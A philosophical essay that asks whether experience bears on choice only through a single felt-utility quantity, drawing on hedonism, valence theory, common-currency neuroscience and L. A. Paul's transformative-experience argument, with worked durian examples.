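# Can a single utility scale capture everything in experience that bears on choice?

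## What the question asks

People decide what to do partly by what each option will be like to live through. Suppose someone with a free evening is choosing between two films. One is a comedy of a kind she has seen many times. It will be comfortable and funny enough, and she will mostly forget it by the weekend. The other follows a village through a famine, and friends whose taste she trusts have told her that it is beautiful and very hard to sit through. She expects to feel much worse during the second film than the first, but she may still choose it.

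Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about how to explain a choice like that. On one view, the two evenings affect her decision only through a single quantity, how good or bad each would feel. If she picks the famine film, she must expect it to feel better overall, perhaps because of the weeks she will spend talking about it. On the opposing view, the film's beauty can affect her decision directly, alongside how good or bad the evening would feel. If the single quantity were all that mattered, someone who knew its value for each evening could choose between them without *simulation*, that is, without imagining either evening or reproducing it in detail in some other way.

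*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to run one's fingers over sandpaper, smell a skunk or become extremely angry (Tye 2025, *Qualia*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Philosophers once tied the word to a theory that people perceive the world through mental items called sense-data. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the word later lost that connection and came to mean simply what an experience is like. Tye remarks that it is difficult to deny that there are qualia in this broad sense, though philosophers still argue about which mental states have them and how they relate to the physical world.

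*Valence* is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it, and it is part of what the experience is like. Kauppinen argues in *What's So Great About Experience?* that if one person finds a Hershey's bar pleasant and another finds it unpleasant, they are not having the same experience. A film can distress and delight someone at the same moment, so giving valence a single number means netting the distress against the delight. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called using one good-bad value per moment a "tolerable oversimplification", according to Mitrouchev's *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (2023).

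A feature of experience is *decision-relevant* if it can change what an agent chooses, or has reason to choose, with everything else held fixed. Hardly anyone doubts that valence is decision-relevant, but people disagree about the other felt features: the beauty of the famine film, its newness to her, and her sense of understanding something for the first time.

### Three meanings of "utility"

Most writers call the single quantity "utility". The word has three different meanings, so readers can easily take an argument that works for one of them as an argument about another.

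*Felt utility* is a quantity of valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. People usually trace the idea to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, but he defined "utility" slightly differently, as an object's tendency to produce pleasure or happiness or to prevent pain (definition quoted in Broome, 1991, *Utility*). Later writers used the word for the pleasure itself.

Bentham also proposed a way to measure pleasures and pains. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he says the value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Only the first two describe the feeling itself, since certainty and nearness depend on the chooser's position. He also counts the chance that more pleasures or pains will follow, but treats it as a property of the act rather than of the pleasure. To judge an act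 by its effect on one person, one adds up the values of all the pleasures it produces and subtracts those of the pains. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this calculation before every decision, and thought it enough to keep the procedure in mind. His list omits the kind of pleasure, an omission that John Stuart Mill later tried to correct.

Bentham's procedure lacked a unit. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He imagined an ideal instrument, the hedonimeter, that would record the height of someone's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. If h(t) is the height at time t, the happiness in an evening is the integral of h(t) over the evening, which is the area between the curve and the zero line, with any area below the line subtracted. Edgeworth also suggested that states that philosophers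 had called better but not more pleasant, such as intellectual exercise, might run faster and so contain more feeling per minute. A state three units above zero that runs at double speed would then score six, and one two units above zero at ordinary speed would score two.

Edgeworth argues that all just noticeable increments of pleasure are equal. If someone preferred one such increment to another, it would have to be because it was more pleasurable. But then it would contain at least two noticeable steps, so it would not be a single increment. The argument assumes that only a difference in pleasure could ground the preference. Edgeworth states this assumption in a parenthesis, where he says that action on any other ground either does not exist or has no bearing on his inquiry. He admitted that he had no real proof. His scale therefore gives no independent support to the idea that only pleasantness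 counts, since he assumed that idea in building it.

*Preference utility* is a number assigned to options so that one option has a higher number than another if and only if the person prefers it. Broome gives this as the textbook definition in *Lessons from economics*. Twentieth-century economists kept Bentham's word "utility" but gave it this new sense. Whether such numbers exist for a given set of preferences is a mathematical question. If the filmgoer prefers the famine film, it has the higher preference utility, whether she prefers it for pleasure, for beauty or because she lost a bet. People maximise utility in this sense by definition, so the fact that they do implies nothing about how they feel.

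Broome thinks that the double usage has done damage, and his main example is persuasive. Many economists assumed that one unit of benefit for certain is as good for a person as an even chance of two units or none. This seems implausible, since the risk itself may be bad for her. Broome thinks the economists had defined utility so that preferences are neutral about risks to it, and because they also used "utility" to mean a person's good, they assumed that risks to her good were neutral too. It is easy to make a similar mistake about experience. In the argument "Everyone maximises utility, utility is pleasure, so everyone maximises pleasure", the meaning of "utility" changes halfway through.

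The third meaning comes from the science of decision-making. A *value signal* is a quantity that a decision mechanism uses to compare unlike options, whether or not anyone feels it. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defends the hypothesis that human choice relies very widely on such a signal. On this hypothesis, options as different as food, money and safety get positions on one continuous dimension, and those positions influence what the person does. Unlike preference utility, this is a claim about the mechanism behind choices, and Sripada stresses that it could turn out false. Critics object, among other things, that some learning methods select actions without calculating the options' values.

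Sripada defines the signal by its effect on decisions and sets aside its links with pleasure, which he takes to be complex. He also allows that people may value an option's attributes, such as comfort and beauty, separately and then combine the results. So even if we knew that the brain compares options on one scale, the dispute about experience would remain open, because the scale might reflect more than pleasantness.

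Kahneman's terms only partly match these three. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish *experienced utility*, the hedonic quality of an experience, from *decision utility*, the weight of an outcome in a decision, which economists infer from choices. Experienced utility is the same as felt utility. Decision utility is close to preference utility, and Kahneman and Sugden (2005) describe it as a representation of preference. To show that the two can differ, Kahneman and colleagues describe a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them, so the toasters have equal decision utility for him despite their very different experienced utility.

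### What it takes for a feature to reduce to utility

A feature of experience is *reducible to utility* if swapping one experience for another of equal felt utility never changes the choice, however much the two differ in that feature.

Suppose the filmgoer can either watch the comedy or have dinner with a friend, and that the comedy would give her 6 units of felt utility and the dinner 7. She chooses dinner. Now replace the comedy with the famine film, and suppose that the film, once its pains and pleasures are netted out, also comes to 6. If beauty is reducible to utility, she still chooses dinner. If she now chooses the film, and nothing else has changed, then its beauty or some other felt feature has made a difference that its felt utility does not account for. (The dinner is there to avoid a tie. Between two options of exactly equal value she might pick either, and her pick would mean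 nothing.)

"Nothing else has changed" means that the two films must cost the same and have the same later effects, including effects on how she feels, unless the 6 units already include them. She must also know what both films would be like. The man with the toasters is indifferent between a shock and no shock only because he has forgotten the shock, so his indifference doesn't show that pain is irrelevant to choice.

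The definition of reducibility follows a familiar pattern in philosophy. Kauppinen relies on the principle that if a thing's value depends on only one respect, two such things can differ in value only if they differ in that respect. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) similarly defines hedonism as the view that a person's pleasures and pains fully determine the respects in which she was well or badly off in her life as a whole. Reducibility applies this pattern to choice, with felt utility as the one respect on which choice depends.

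The *one-scale view* holds that experience bears on choice only through felt utility, which is a single quantity. Every other felt feature is then reducible. Novelty, for example, may still matter a great deal, but only by making the experience more pleasant. The *pluralist view* holds that at least one felt feature other than valence bears on choice in its own right, and so is not reducible.

Pluralists need not think that these features are *incommensurable*, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. The filmgoer might trade a definite amount of comfort for a definite amount of beauty, and an observer could then give each evening a single score equal to its felt utility plus some multiple of its beauty. That score might serve as her preference utility, and her brain might even compute something like it as a value signal. But it would not be her felt utility, and the one-scale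 view would still be false of her.

A single clear case like the dinner example would refute the one-scale view, at least for the person in question. Such cases are hard to find because an investigator has to establish that the two experiences are equal in felt utility without relying on the choice. An investigator who infers felt utility from the choice will conclude, whenever the filmgoer switches to the famine film, that it must have felt better than 6. No evidence could then refute the one-scale view, but it would no longer be a claim about feeling.

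### Good for her, reason to choose, and what moves her

The definition uses the phrase "the choice", and writers on this subject often treat three questions about choices as one: what is good for a person, what she has reason to choose, and what actually motivates her.

The answers can differ for the same evening. Suppose the filmgoer's friend is in hospital. An evening at the bedside might be worse for the filmgoer than either film and still be what she has most reason to choose. But she might put on the comedy out of habit. Her well-being is what is good for her in this sense. In *What happiness science can learn from John Stuart Mill*, van der Deijl (2016) defines well-being as how well a life is going for the person whose life it is.

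Bentham merged two of the questions in the opening lines of his book, where he calls pain and pleasure "sovereign masters" that determine both what people ought to do and what they will do. Economists have tended to merge a different pair. Broome notes that they commonly take one thing to be better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it, so on their view she cannot prefer what is worse for her. Kahneman and colleagues, by contrast, expressly decline to endorse Bentham's claim, and they offer their theory only for situations in which "a separate value judgment" has already established felt utility as a relevant standard.

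Someone can accept the one-scale view as an answer to one of these questions and reject it as an answer to another, and each question requires a different kind of evidence. If experiments showed that people regularly give up pleasantness for beauty, with everything else held equal, the one-scale view would fail as an account of what moves them. A defender could still claim that these people choose badly, like the man who reaches for the wrong toaster. Conversely, a finding that people always pursue the pleasanter option would not show that they have no reason to do otherwise.

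### A dispute about experience only

The one-scale view concerns only how experience counts, not whether anything else does. Kauppinen holds a version of it about value, on which the more pleasant an experience is, considered merely as an experience, the better it is for the person who has it. He rejects the much stronger thesis that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. He thinks achievement, personal relationships and meaning in life are also good for people, and that they usually matter more than the quality of the experience in large decisions such as whether to have a child.

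This limits what the filmgoer's choice can prove. If she picks the famine film because she thinks she ought to know what happened in that village, she is choosing it for the knowledge, and a one-scale theorist about experience can agree that knowledge is worth having. The pluralist needs a case in which the choice depends on something in the experience itself, apart from its valence and anything it brings the chooser. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is Kauppinen's target, thinks there are many such cases. In a passage Kauppinen quotes, she says the values of experiences "are not merely values of pleasure and pain".

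Kauppinen ends by widening his initial term "pleasant" to "broadly hedonic", to include moods such as calm and states of absorption, which he thinks may add to a person's happiness beyond how pleasant they are. The one-scale view is intact if calm counts only because it feels good, but if it counts for something more, he has already admitted a felt feature other than valence, even if he calls it hedonic.

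## The case for a single scale

Supporters of the one-scale view can draw on three theories, which concern what makes experiences good, what pleasure is, and how brains choose. Each theory has a careful defender, but none of these defenders argues for the one-scale view as a whole.

### What good experiences have in common

Kauppinen begins with experiences he is confident are good for at least some people: tasting a favourite raspberry ice cream, performing music with friends for an excited audience, hearing one's son come up with a delightful new word, feeling a medication take effect. His bad experiences include getting tongue-tied in front of respected colleagues and burning a hand in the steam from a sauna stove. The good experiences feel very different, but all are pleasant, and the bad ones are all unpleasant. He proposes that pleasantness is what makes an experience good, leaving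 aside its consequences.

If music-making were good because of one distinctive feel and ice cream because of another, good experiences would have nothing in common as experiences except being good, which Kauppinen finds highly dubious. (He thinks novelty and variety are good only for what they bring, such as relief from boredom.) His argument works well against a pluralist who gives every experience its own kind of value, but less well against one with a short list of values, such as pleasure, beauty and understanding, because she can also explain what makes each experience good. Kauppinen also allows that there may be many ways of being pleasant, and if they share no common feeling, his own explanation is less unified than it appears.

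Even if Kauppinen is right, his thesis would not settle the large decisions in which he gives more weight to achievement and relationships. In one of his examples, Gauguin presumably could not have known what it would be like to leave his family for Tahiti, but he could have known that it was better for him to become a great artist than to remain a mediocre one. Kauppinen adds that achievement and pleasure are plausibly incommensurable. So someone who knew exactly how pleasant each option would be might still have to weigh that pleasure against goods that can't be measured in the same unit.

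Kauppinen's "broadly hedonic" version is harder to fit on a single scale. It counts moods and absorption as well as pleasantness, and holds that an experience is better the more it directly contributes to happiness. Kauppinen adopts it partly because the philosopher Dan Haybron had argued that some pleasures do not move us emotionally and so add nothing to our happiness. Whether this version still has only one dimension depends on what happiness is, and Kauppinen has given two accounts of that.

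Kauppinen (2014), in *Meaning and Happiness*, calls happiness a "multidimensional affective condition" made up of mood, emotion and hedonic quality, and counts a felt sense of purpose among its central parts. On this view, one of two equally pleasant evenings could contribute more to happiness because it felt more purposeful. A single score that combined these parts would not be felt utility.

Kauppinen's later account, in *Virtue, Happiness, and Emotion* (2022), is closer to a single scale. It holds that people are happy, roughly, to the extent that their experiences of the things that matter to them are predominantly positive in valence. Valence is now the only felt ingredient, but it is weighted by how much those things matter to the person. Suppose a woman gets 3 units of pleasure from a snack and 3 from hearing that her friend is out of hospital, and her friend matters ten times as much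 to her as the snack. If the weights simply multiply, the news adds ten times as much to her happiness, although the two pleasures feel equally good. If the weight belongs to her concerns and not to the experience, as a one-scale theorist could say, then she could know how good each experience feels and still not know how much each should count. The one-scale view needs Kauppinen's original thesis, with pleasantness alone as the measure.

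### Valence as a common scale

A hungry animal outside a beehive has to compare honey with stings. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that animals and people use valence to make such comparisons. In *Valence and Value*, Carruthers (2018) argued that valence is a single natural kind, found in pains, emotions, moods and felt desires, and that it seems to play a fundamental part in motivating all kinds of intentional action.

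Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, argues that valence is an *analogue-magnitude representation* of value, which stands for an amount by being greater or smaller itself, without any symbols. People represent number this way when they see, without counting, that one crowd is bigger than another. On this view, the pleasure of a ripe strawberry presents the strawberry as good to some degree, and can do so even to a creature that has no concept of goodness. Carruthers takes this value to be adaptive value, which is roughly how much a thing contributes to survival and reproduction.

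On this account, someone making a decision imagines each option, and the brain's evaluative systems respond to each with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. She generally takes the option with the highest overall valence, unless it conflicts with goals she already has. Valence also drives learning. A person about to eat an apple expects a certain amount of pleasure, and the value she has stored for apples rises a little if the apple is better than expected and falls if it is worse. The change can also be sudden. Someone who wakes up vomiting after a chicken salad may be unable to face chicken for weeks.

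Carruthers prefers "common scale" to "common currency" because largely separate brain networks handle positive and negative valence. He thinks the mind has two magnitudes that it can compare directly, rather than a single dimension running from bad through neutral to good. The one-scale view can accept this if choice depends only on the difference between the two magnitudes. Suppose one film gives 7 units of pleasure and 1 of distress, and another gives 6 units of pleasure and no distress. The difference is 6 for both. If the filmgoer would trade either film for the same things, a single number is enough. If she avoids the first because it contains any distress at all, an observer needs both numbers to predict her choice, even though both measure valence.

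The main rival theory treats valence as a graded command. According to the philosophers Barlassina and Hayward, a pleasant experience carries the instruction "more of me!" and an unpleasant one "less of me!", with greater or lesser urgency. Carruthers argues that the command is unnecessary because valence reliably carries information about adaptive value, which he thinks is enough to explain its role in learning and choice. He also argues that a command to act should appear near the brain areas that plan movement, whereas neuroscientists find valence signals elsewhere, in regions such as the ventral striatum, the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex (the part of the frontal lobe just behind the eyes). He adds that people stare at gruesome accidents, when they should look away if their horror were an instruction to have less of the experience.

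The accident example is weaker than the other two arguments, since curiosity might overpower the command. But the one-scale view doesn't depend on which theory of valence is right, because commands of different urgency can be compared just as well as representations of different amounts of value. The two theories disagree about what a person is pursuing when she follows her valence. If valence is a command about experience, then any decision based on it aims at getting or avoiding an experience. Carruthers (2024), describing his book *Human Motives*, rejects that conclusion, though he accepts that pleasure and displeasure are the common currency of all decision-making. He argues that someone who saves a life does it because saving the life strikes her as good, and that her anticipated pleasure just *is* its striking her that way, so she need not expect to feel good afterwards.

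This is a large concession to the pluralist. Suppose the filmgoer, on her sofa, finds the thought of the famine film very good because the film is beautiful. That response is a valence, and it may lead her to choose the film. But it is a response to a thought she has beforehand, and the evening in the cinema may still feel worse than the comedy would. So on Carruthers's account, every option could compete on one scale of pleasure and displeasure at the moment of choice, and the beauty of an experience could still influence choices by more than it adds to how good the experience feels. The one-scale view also requires the response on the sofa to depend only on how the evening itself would feel.

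### The "How else?" argument and the brain

Sripada defends a common currency without deciding what it is made of. His "How else?" argument starts from the fact that people constantly trade off unlike goods. Without a common quantity, a mind would have to store the trade-offs themselves. Even if each pair of goods had one fixed exchange rate, twenty goods would need 190 rates, while a common scale would need only twenty values. If one food stopped being nourishing, the mind would have to revise nineteen rates instead of one value. Real trade-offs also change with hunger and with how much of each good a person already has, and Sripada thinks storing them directly is prohibitively complex even for two goods.

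The argument shows that a common scale would be useful, which is some reason to expect that evolution or learning produced one, but it doesn't show that brains use one for any particular choice. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) describe other ways to choose. Someone looking for a flat can pick the cheapest, or compare two flats on price, size and neighbourhood and take the one that is better on more of these. Someone offered an orange or a car usually knows at once which she needs. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values but deny that it normally does.

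More direct support comes from brain imaging. Sripada cites studies in which activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of what people are offered, including food, money, attractive faces, consumer items and moral outcomes. This activity also predicts what people choose or how they trade one good for another. Even critics of the common currency accept much of this. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, report that activity in overlapping regions tracks amounts of money, the pleasantness of smells, the attractiveness of faces and the beauty of natural scenes. In one study they describe, activity in part of this area tracked the rate at which participants exchanged money for the sight of attractive faces.

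Hayden and Niv doubt that these signals represent value. A signal that rises with value might instead reflect attention, arousal or a plan to act, all of which tend to be stronger when more is at stake. In an early experiment on monkeys, neurons responded weakly to a reward when paired with a better one and strongly when paired with a worse one, so they seemed to register its rank in the pair. Other experiments found responses that varied less with the alternative. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test that, as far as they knew, no one had tried. A monkey would learn that two pictures each predict 0.1 ml of juice and that a third predicts 0.2 ml. If neurons encode value on a common scale, they should respond to the first two pictures, shown together for the first time, much as they respond to the third.

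Another problem is that activity can track value without affecting the choice. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) cites evidence that electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex biases or disrupts the choices of monkeys. But the title of another paper, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), gives the opposite result for one part of the region. And according to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), experiments that damaged or silenced the region have had conflicting results. Sripada replies to four objections in detail, and this doubt about the neural evidence is not among them. The imaging makes a shared value signal plausible, but I would not rest the case on it. <br>

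### Learning, rival systems and shortcuts

Hayden and Niv's best-known objection comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards. Some methods estimate the value of each action and pick the action with the highest value. Others, called policy-gradient methods, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Hayden and Niv imagine a learner with four possible actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that uses a policy-gradient method, or a closely related one, may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes the third action, which is as good as any, but you can't tell from its weights that the second action is better than the first or that the fourth is as good as the third.

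Sripada replies by distinguishing the *decision phase* from the *learning phase*. This learner doesn't use values when it acts, but it needed them to learn its weights. After each run of actions, it raised the weights of actions that led to more total reward and lowered the others. That total put different kinds of reward, such as nourishment and safety, on one scale.

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, make the same point with the equation behind these methods. Let π(a|s) be the probability of taking action a in situation s, and let J be the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less. The agent improves by changing its policy in the direction

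∇J = E[Q(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s)],

where E is an average over situations and actions, and Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect from taking a in s and following the current policy afterwards. The second factor is the direction that makes the action more likely, and Q determines how much that direction counts. Q is a value, so the method uses values even if the agent discards each estimate after using it.

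I think this reply is right to reject the label "value-free", and Hayden and Niv partly accept it, since they grant that reinforcement-learning models presuppose rewards in a common currency. But Fox and Loewenstein also trace the need for value to the assumption that the agent is maximising a sum of rewards. If real animals do something else, the equation is no evidence that they have a common currency. The reply also doesn't refute Hayden and Niv's claim about the moment of choice. They cite an experiment in which people learned about one pair of options that sometimes brought a gain and another pair that sometimes brought a loss. When offered the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second, people tended to take the one from the second. They seem to have learned that it was the right choice in its own pair, rather than learning its value.

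A second objection is that the brain has several systems for guiding action, and their outputs may have no common unit. In Sripada's example, a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit-like system only recommends B. He answers that value can also work at a *meta-level*, where the agent compares the systems themselves on past accuracy, speed and effort, and then follows the one with the higher expected value. There is some evidence that people do this. In experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman, people planned more when accuracy earned them more, but only in settings where planning improved their accuracy. If they had simply planned harder whenever the stakes rose, they would have done so in the other settings too.

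Sripada treats heuristics, or decision shortcuts, in a similar way. In elimination by aspects, for example, a person drops every option that lacks the most important feature, then every option that lacks the next, until one remains. Sripada argues that value guides which shortcut people use, because they learn which ones bring good results in which situations. He concedes that a person using a shortcut does not choose among the options directly by their value.

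This concession matters a good deal for the one-scale view. If the filmgoer first rules out anything distressing and then anything over two hours, she never estimates how good each evening would feel overall. The meta-level value that explains her shortcut is the expected payoff of using that procedure, which doesn't place the two evenings on a scale of pleasantness. A one-scale theorist can still say that she *ought* to choose by overall pleasantness and uses the shortcut to save effort. But that is a claim about what she has reason to do, and Sripada's evidence is about what moves her.

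Sripada's remaining distinction concerns inconsistent choices. Suppose employers are split evenly between candidate A, who has a good personality, and candidate B, who has a strong work ethic. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles A takes many choices away from A and few from B. No fixed ranking of A against B predicts this. Sripada replies that this is a problem only for a *formal* currency, preference utility, which requires consistent preferences. His own currency is *mechanistic*, a quantity that the mind builds up while deciding. The candidates gain or lose support as attention moves between personality and work ethic. A and the newcomer split the wins when attention is on personality, while B keeps all the wins when it is on work ethic.

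This model explains the pattern, but it makes value depend on what else is on offer and where attention falls. Hayden and Niv warn that if value can shift with every recent event, it may explain nothing that the events don't already explain. Sripada rightly answers that models like this one make specific predictions that could fail, but he also says that the overall evidence is not decisive. He makes a good case that some common quantity shapes much of human choice, often through earlier learning or the selection of a strategy. Hayden and Niv still have good grounds for denying that people routinely choose by comparing one stored number per option.

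### From value signal to felt utility

Even if Sripada is right about everything, the one-scale view still requires the common quantity to be felt utility, and his definition leaves that open. Hayden and Niv, on the other side of the debate, define the quantity as worth revealed by preference, which they note covers wanting but not liking.

The imaging studies have the same limit. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* explains that "subjective value" in economics refers to what a person chooses, not to conscious pleasantness. Experimenters may measure it by how much people will pay for a food in an auction. If the filmgoer would pay more for the famine film because it is beautiful, a signal that tracks her willingness to pay should be higher for that film, whether or not she expects to enjoy it more. Some of the studies use ratings of pleasantness, and others use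 ratings of beauty. But a pluralist who thinks people trade beauty against pleasure would expect one region to track both.

Carruthers would close the gap by identifying the common currency with valence. But he supports this partly with the same imaging studies that Sripada cites, and if those studies mostly measure choice, they cannot establish that the two are identical. He also holds that valence can be unconscious, and in *Pleasure and Desire* he gives the example of reward signals that the gut sends to the brain in response to sugar and fat. Such a signal could steer someone towards a dessert without being part of how anything feels to her. In that case it would not be felt utility, even if it were valence in his sense.

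Kauppinen's thesis cannot supply the missing evidence either, because it concerns which experiences are good for people, not which quantity their brains compute. Getting that evidence would require measuring pleasantness separately and checking whether choices follow it, as the physiologist Michel Cabanac tried to do.

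## Why a single scale would let an agent skip the simulation

In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul argues that people cannot make some of their largest decisions rationally, at least not in the way they would like to, because they cannot find out beforehand what the options would be like for them. If felt utility were all that mattered about an experience when people choose, they would have a way around this problem.

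### Paul's sceptical argument

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) examines the decision whether to have a first child. The usual advice is to imagine life with a baby and life without one, and pick the life that seems better. Paul asks whether this meets the standard of ordinary decision theory. Under that standard, a person gives each possible outcome of an act a value and a probability, multiplies the two, adds up the results and chooses the act with the highest total. Rough estimates are enough, but Paul assumes that the values represent something psychologically real, such as how good the person takes each outcome to be.

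The couple care mainly about what being parents will be like, so the value of having a child depends largely on that. Paul thinks they cannot know what it will be like. She compares them to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who has learned all of colour science inside a black-and-white room. Mary doesn't know what it is like to see red, and nothing she has experienced lets her work it out. She can't tell whether red will delight her or frighten her, or how strongly, so Paul concludes that she can't know the value of seeing it. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something that she could learn only by having it. She thinks that having a first child is such an experience, so the couple cannot assign it a value. In her view, if they decide by imagining parenthood, their choice is not rational, whether they have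 the child or not.

In a talk, *The Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul gives a smaller example. Someone at breakfast in Thailand can have pineapple, which she likes, or durian, a fruit that some people adore and others find repulsive. She has never tasted durian, so Paul says the utility of eating it is "not defined". The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier asked how this differed from any other uncertainty. Paul replied that people normally know how much they would value each outcome but not which one will happen. The person at breakfast can be certain that she will taste durian if she orders it and still not know how much she would value it.

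The psychologist Fiery Cushman then asked whether utility covers all the qualia, or felt qualities of experience, that bear on a decision. If it does, he suggested, a childless person already knows what utility is, parents can tell her how much of it they have, and she needs to simulate nothing else. But if some relevant qualia don't translate into utility, she has to simulate those too, and she may not be able to if she has never had them. Paul answered that people should not think of utility as simple pleasure and pain.

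### The reply in steps

Kauppinen thinks that experiences considered merely as experiences matter only for their hedonic quality. Kauppinen infers that "our epistemic burden is reduced", because a chooser needs to know only how good an experience feels, not exactly what it is like. Even someone with only a faint idea of what durian tastes like knows that eating it will be less horrible than having a tooth pulled and less enjoyable than winning a Nobel Prize.

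Kauppinen doesn't think such estimates are easy. He cites the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who report that people are bad at predicting their feelings and most often overestimate how much an event will affect them. This reassures him somewhat, because it suggests that most big choices change long-run happiness less than people fear, so a bad estimate does less harm. But he concedes that Paul's argument still holds in the rare cases where a choice has a large, lasting and unpredictable effect on experience.

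Kauppinen's point is easy to turn into a formal argument. Suppose someone is choosing between a new experience and a familiar one, and that only the experiences themselves matter to the choice.

1. Experience bears on choice only through felt utility, which is a single quantity.
2. The chooser can get readings of the felt utility of the new experience, such as other people's ratings, without having the experience or simulating it.
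3. Those readings hold for her, on this occasion.
4. The felt utility of the experience does not depend on what else is happening in her life, or the readings already allow for that.
5. So she can estimate the felt utility of the new experience, compare it with that of the familiar one, and choose, without simulating the new one.

Any of the premises could be false even if the others are true. If pleasantness doesn't form a single scale, the agent has no single quantity to measure. The quantity also has to be felt utility, because preference utility only summarises preferences the agent hasn't formed yet.

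*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) makes the best case that readings are available. It accepts that nobody can fully know in advance what an epistemically transformative experience is like, but denies that this leaves people unable to judge its value. Suppose Mary reads about a Mystery Closet at a funfair, where customers undergo an extremely rare experience. Thousands have tried it, all of them valued it greatly, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too, and it would be rational for her to go in. Behaviour can also provide evidence. Anyone who watches a dog run along a beach with its tail wagging can tell that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. And someone who has hated every intensely salty food she has tried can expect to dislike Vegemite, a salty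 Australian spread.

Other people's ratings can mislead a chooser in two ways. The experience may feel different to her from how it felt to them, or it may feel the same but she may use the numbers differently, so that their 6 is her 4. Her own past ratings can also mislead her if her tastes or standards have changed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that choosing for a future self resembles dividing resources between people, because both require comparing values between minds that have no access to each other.

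The rating of an experience can depend on its context. Someone might give orange juice a 5 on most mornings and a −3 just after brushing her teeth, and she could not have predicted the −3 from separate ratings of the juice and the toothpaste. She could collect ratings of the combination, but there are far too many combinations of experiences for people to rate them all. Parenthood is especially difficult to rate because it alters so many other experiences. A new parent may enjoy an evening with friends less than she used to, so if she adds a rating for "having a baby" to her old ratings for everything else, the total will be wrong.

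### An example with numbers

Suppose the person at breakfast gets 5 units of felt utility from pineapple. Five people who have eaten durian rate it 6, 7, 4, 8 and 5 on the same scale, which gives a mean of 6. If she has no reason to think she is more like one of them than another, 6 is her best estimate for herself, and she orders the durian. She makes this choice without imagining the taste or using any description of it.

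Now suppose she learns instead that people are of two types. One type rates durian 8 and the other rates it −4, and she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she is of the first type. Her expected felt utility from durian is

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−4) = 5.6 − 1.2 = 4.4,

which is less than 5, so she orders the pineapple, even though she will probably love durian. For durian to be the better bet, she would have to be more than 75 per cent sure that she was of the first type.

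She still doesn't need to know what durian tastes like, but it would be useful to know her own type. If she could find that out before ordering, she would have a 0.7 chance of eating durian at 8 and a 0.3 chance of eating pineapple at 5, an average of 7.1. That is 2.1 units more than she gets by ordering pineapple without knowing her type. An accurate simulation of the taste would therefore be worth at most 2.1 units to her, and any other way of learning her type would be worth just as much. Suppose she likes strong blue cheese, as do 80 per cent of the first type but only 20 per cent of the second. Her chance of being of the first type rises to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.9, and the expected felt utility of durian rises to about 6.8. Since this is more than the 5 she would get from pineapple, she can order the durian without simulating its taste.

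### Treating one's own utility as an unknown

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, proposes a general method of this kind. Decision theory already deals with ignorance about the world, so he suggests that a chooser treat her own utility as another unknown fact about the world. He had tried out the idea in a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, with an example he calls the Room of Unknown Outcome. Anyone who enters the room either gains or loses £5. Beforehand, a person doesn't know the utility of going in, but she can give each outcome a probability and work out the average utility.

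Vegemite is harder, because someone who has never eaten it can't list all the ways it might taste. Pettigrew's solution is to list the possible utilities instead. The value V of an act A is then

V(A) = Σ u × p(my utility for A is u),

where the sum runs over every utility u that the act might have for the chooser, and p is her probability for each. The durian calculation has this form, with 8 and −4 as the possible utilities. She can use ordinary evidence to set the probabilities. If a survey of people like her finds that 70 per cent assign a high utility to being a parent and 30 per cent a low one, she might begin by giving herself a 70 per cent chance of a high utility.

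Setting the probabilities is the difficult part. Suppose a person knows only that her utility for Vegemite is −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30. She might give each number a probability of one fifth, but for all she knows there are fifteen possible tastes with a utility of −50 and only one with a utility of −100. If she has evidence from other people, she has to decide which of them are similar enough to her to count. If the experience is parenthood, some of them may also be under social pressure to say they love it. Pettigrew answers that these difficulties all arise elsewhere. A doctor, for instance, has to decide which group of past patients her present patient most resembles.

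He is right that new experiences don't create these problems, but the problems are no easier to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a defence of Paul on which a person may have a trait, not obvious to detect, that puts her in a different group from most of the people who testify. More ratings won't help in that case, because the person at breakfast would know that there are two types of people but have no good way to arrive at the 0.7.

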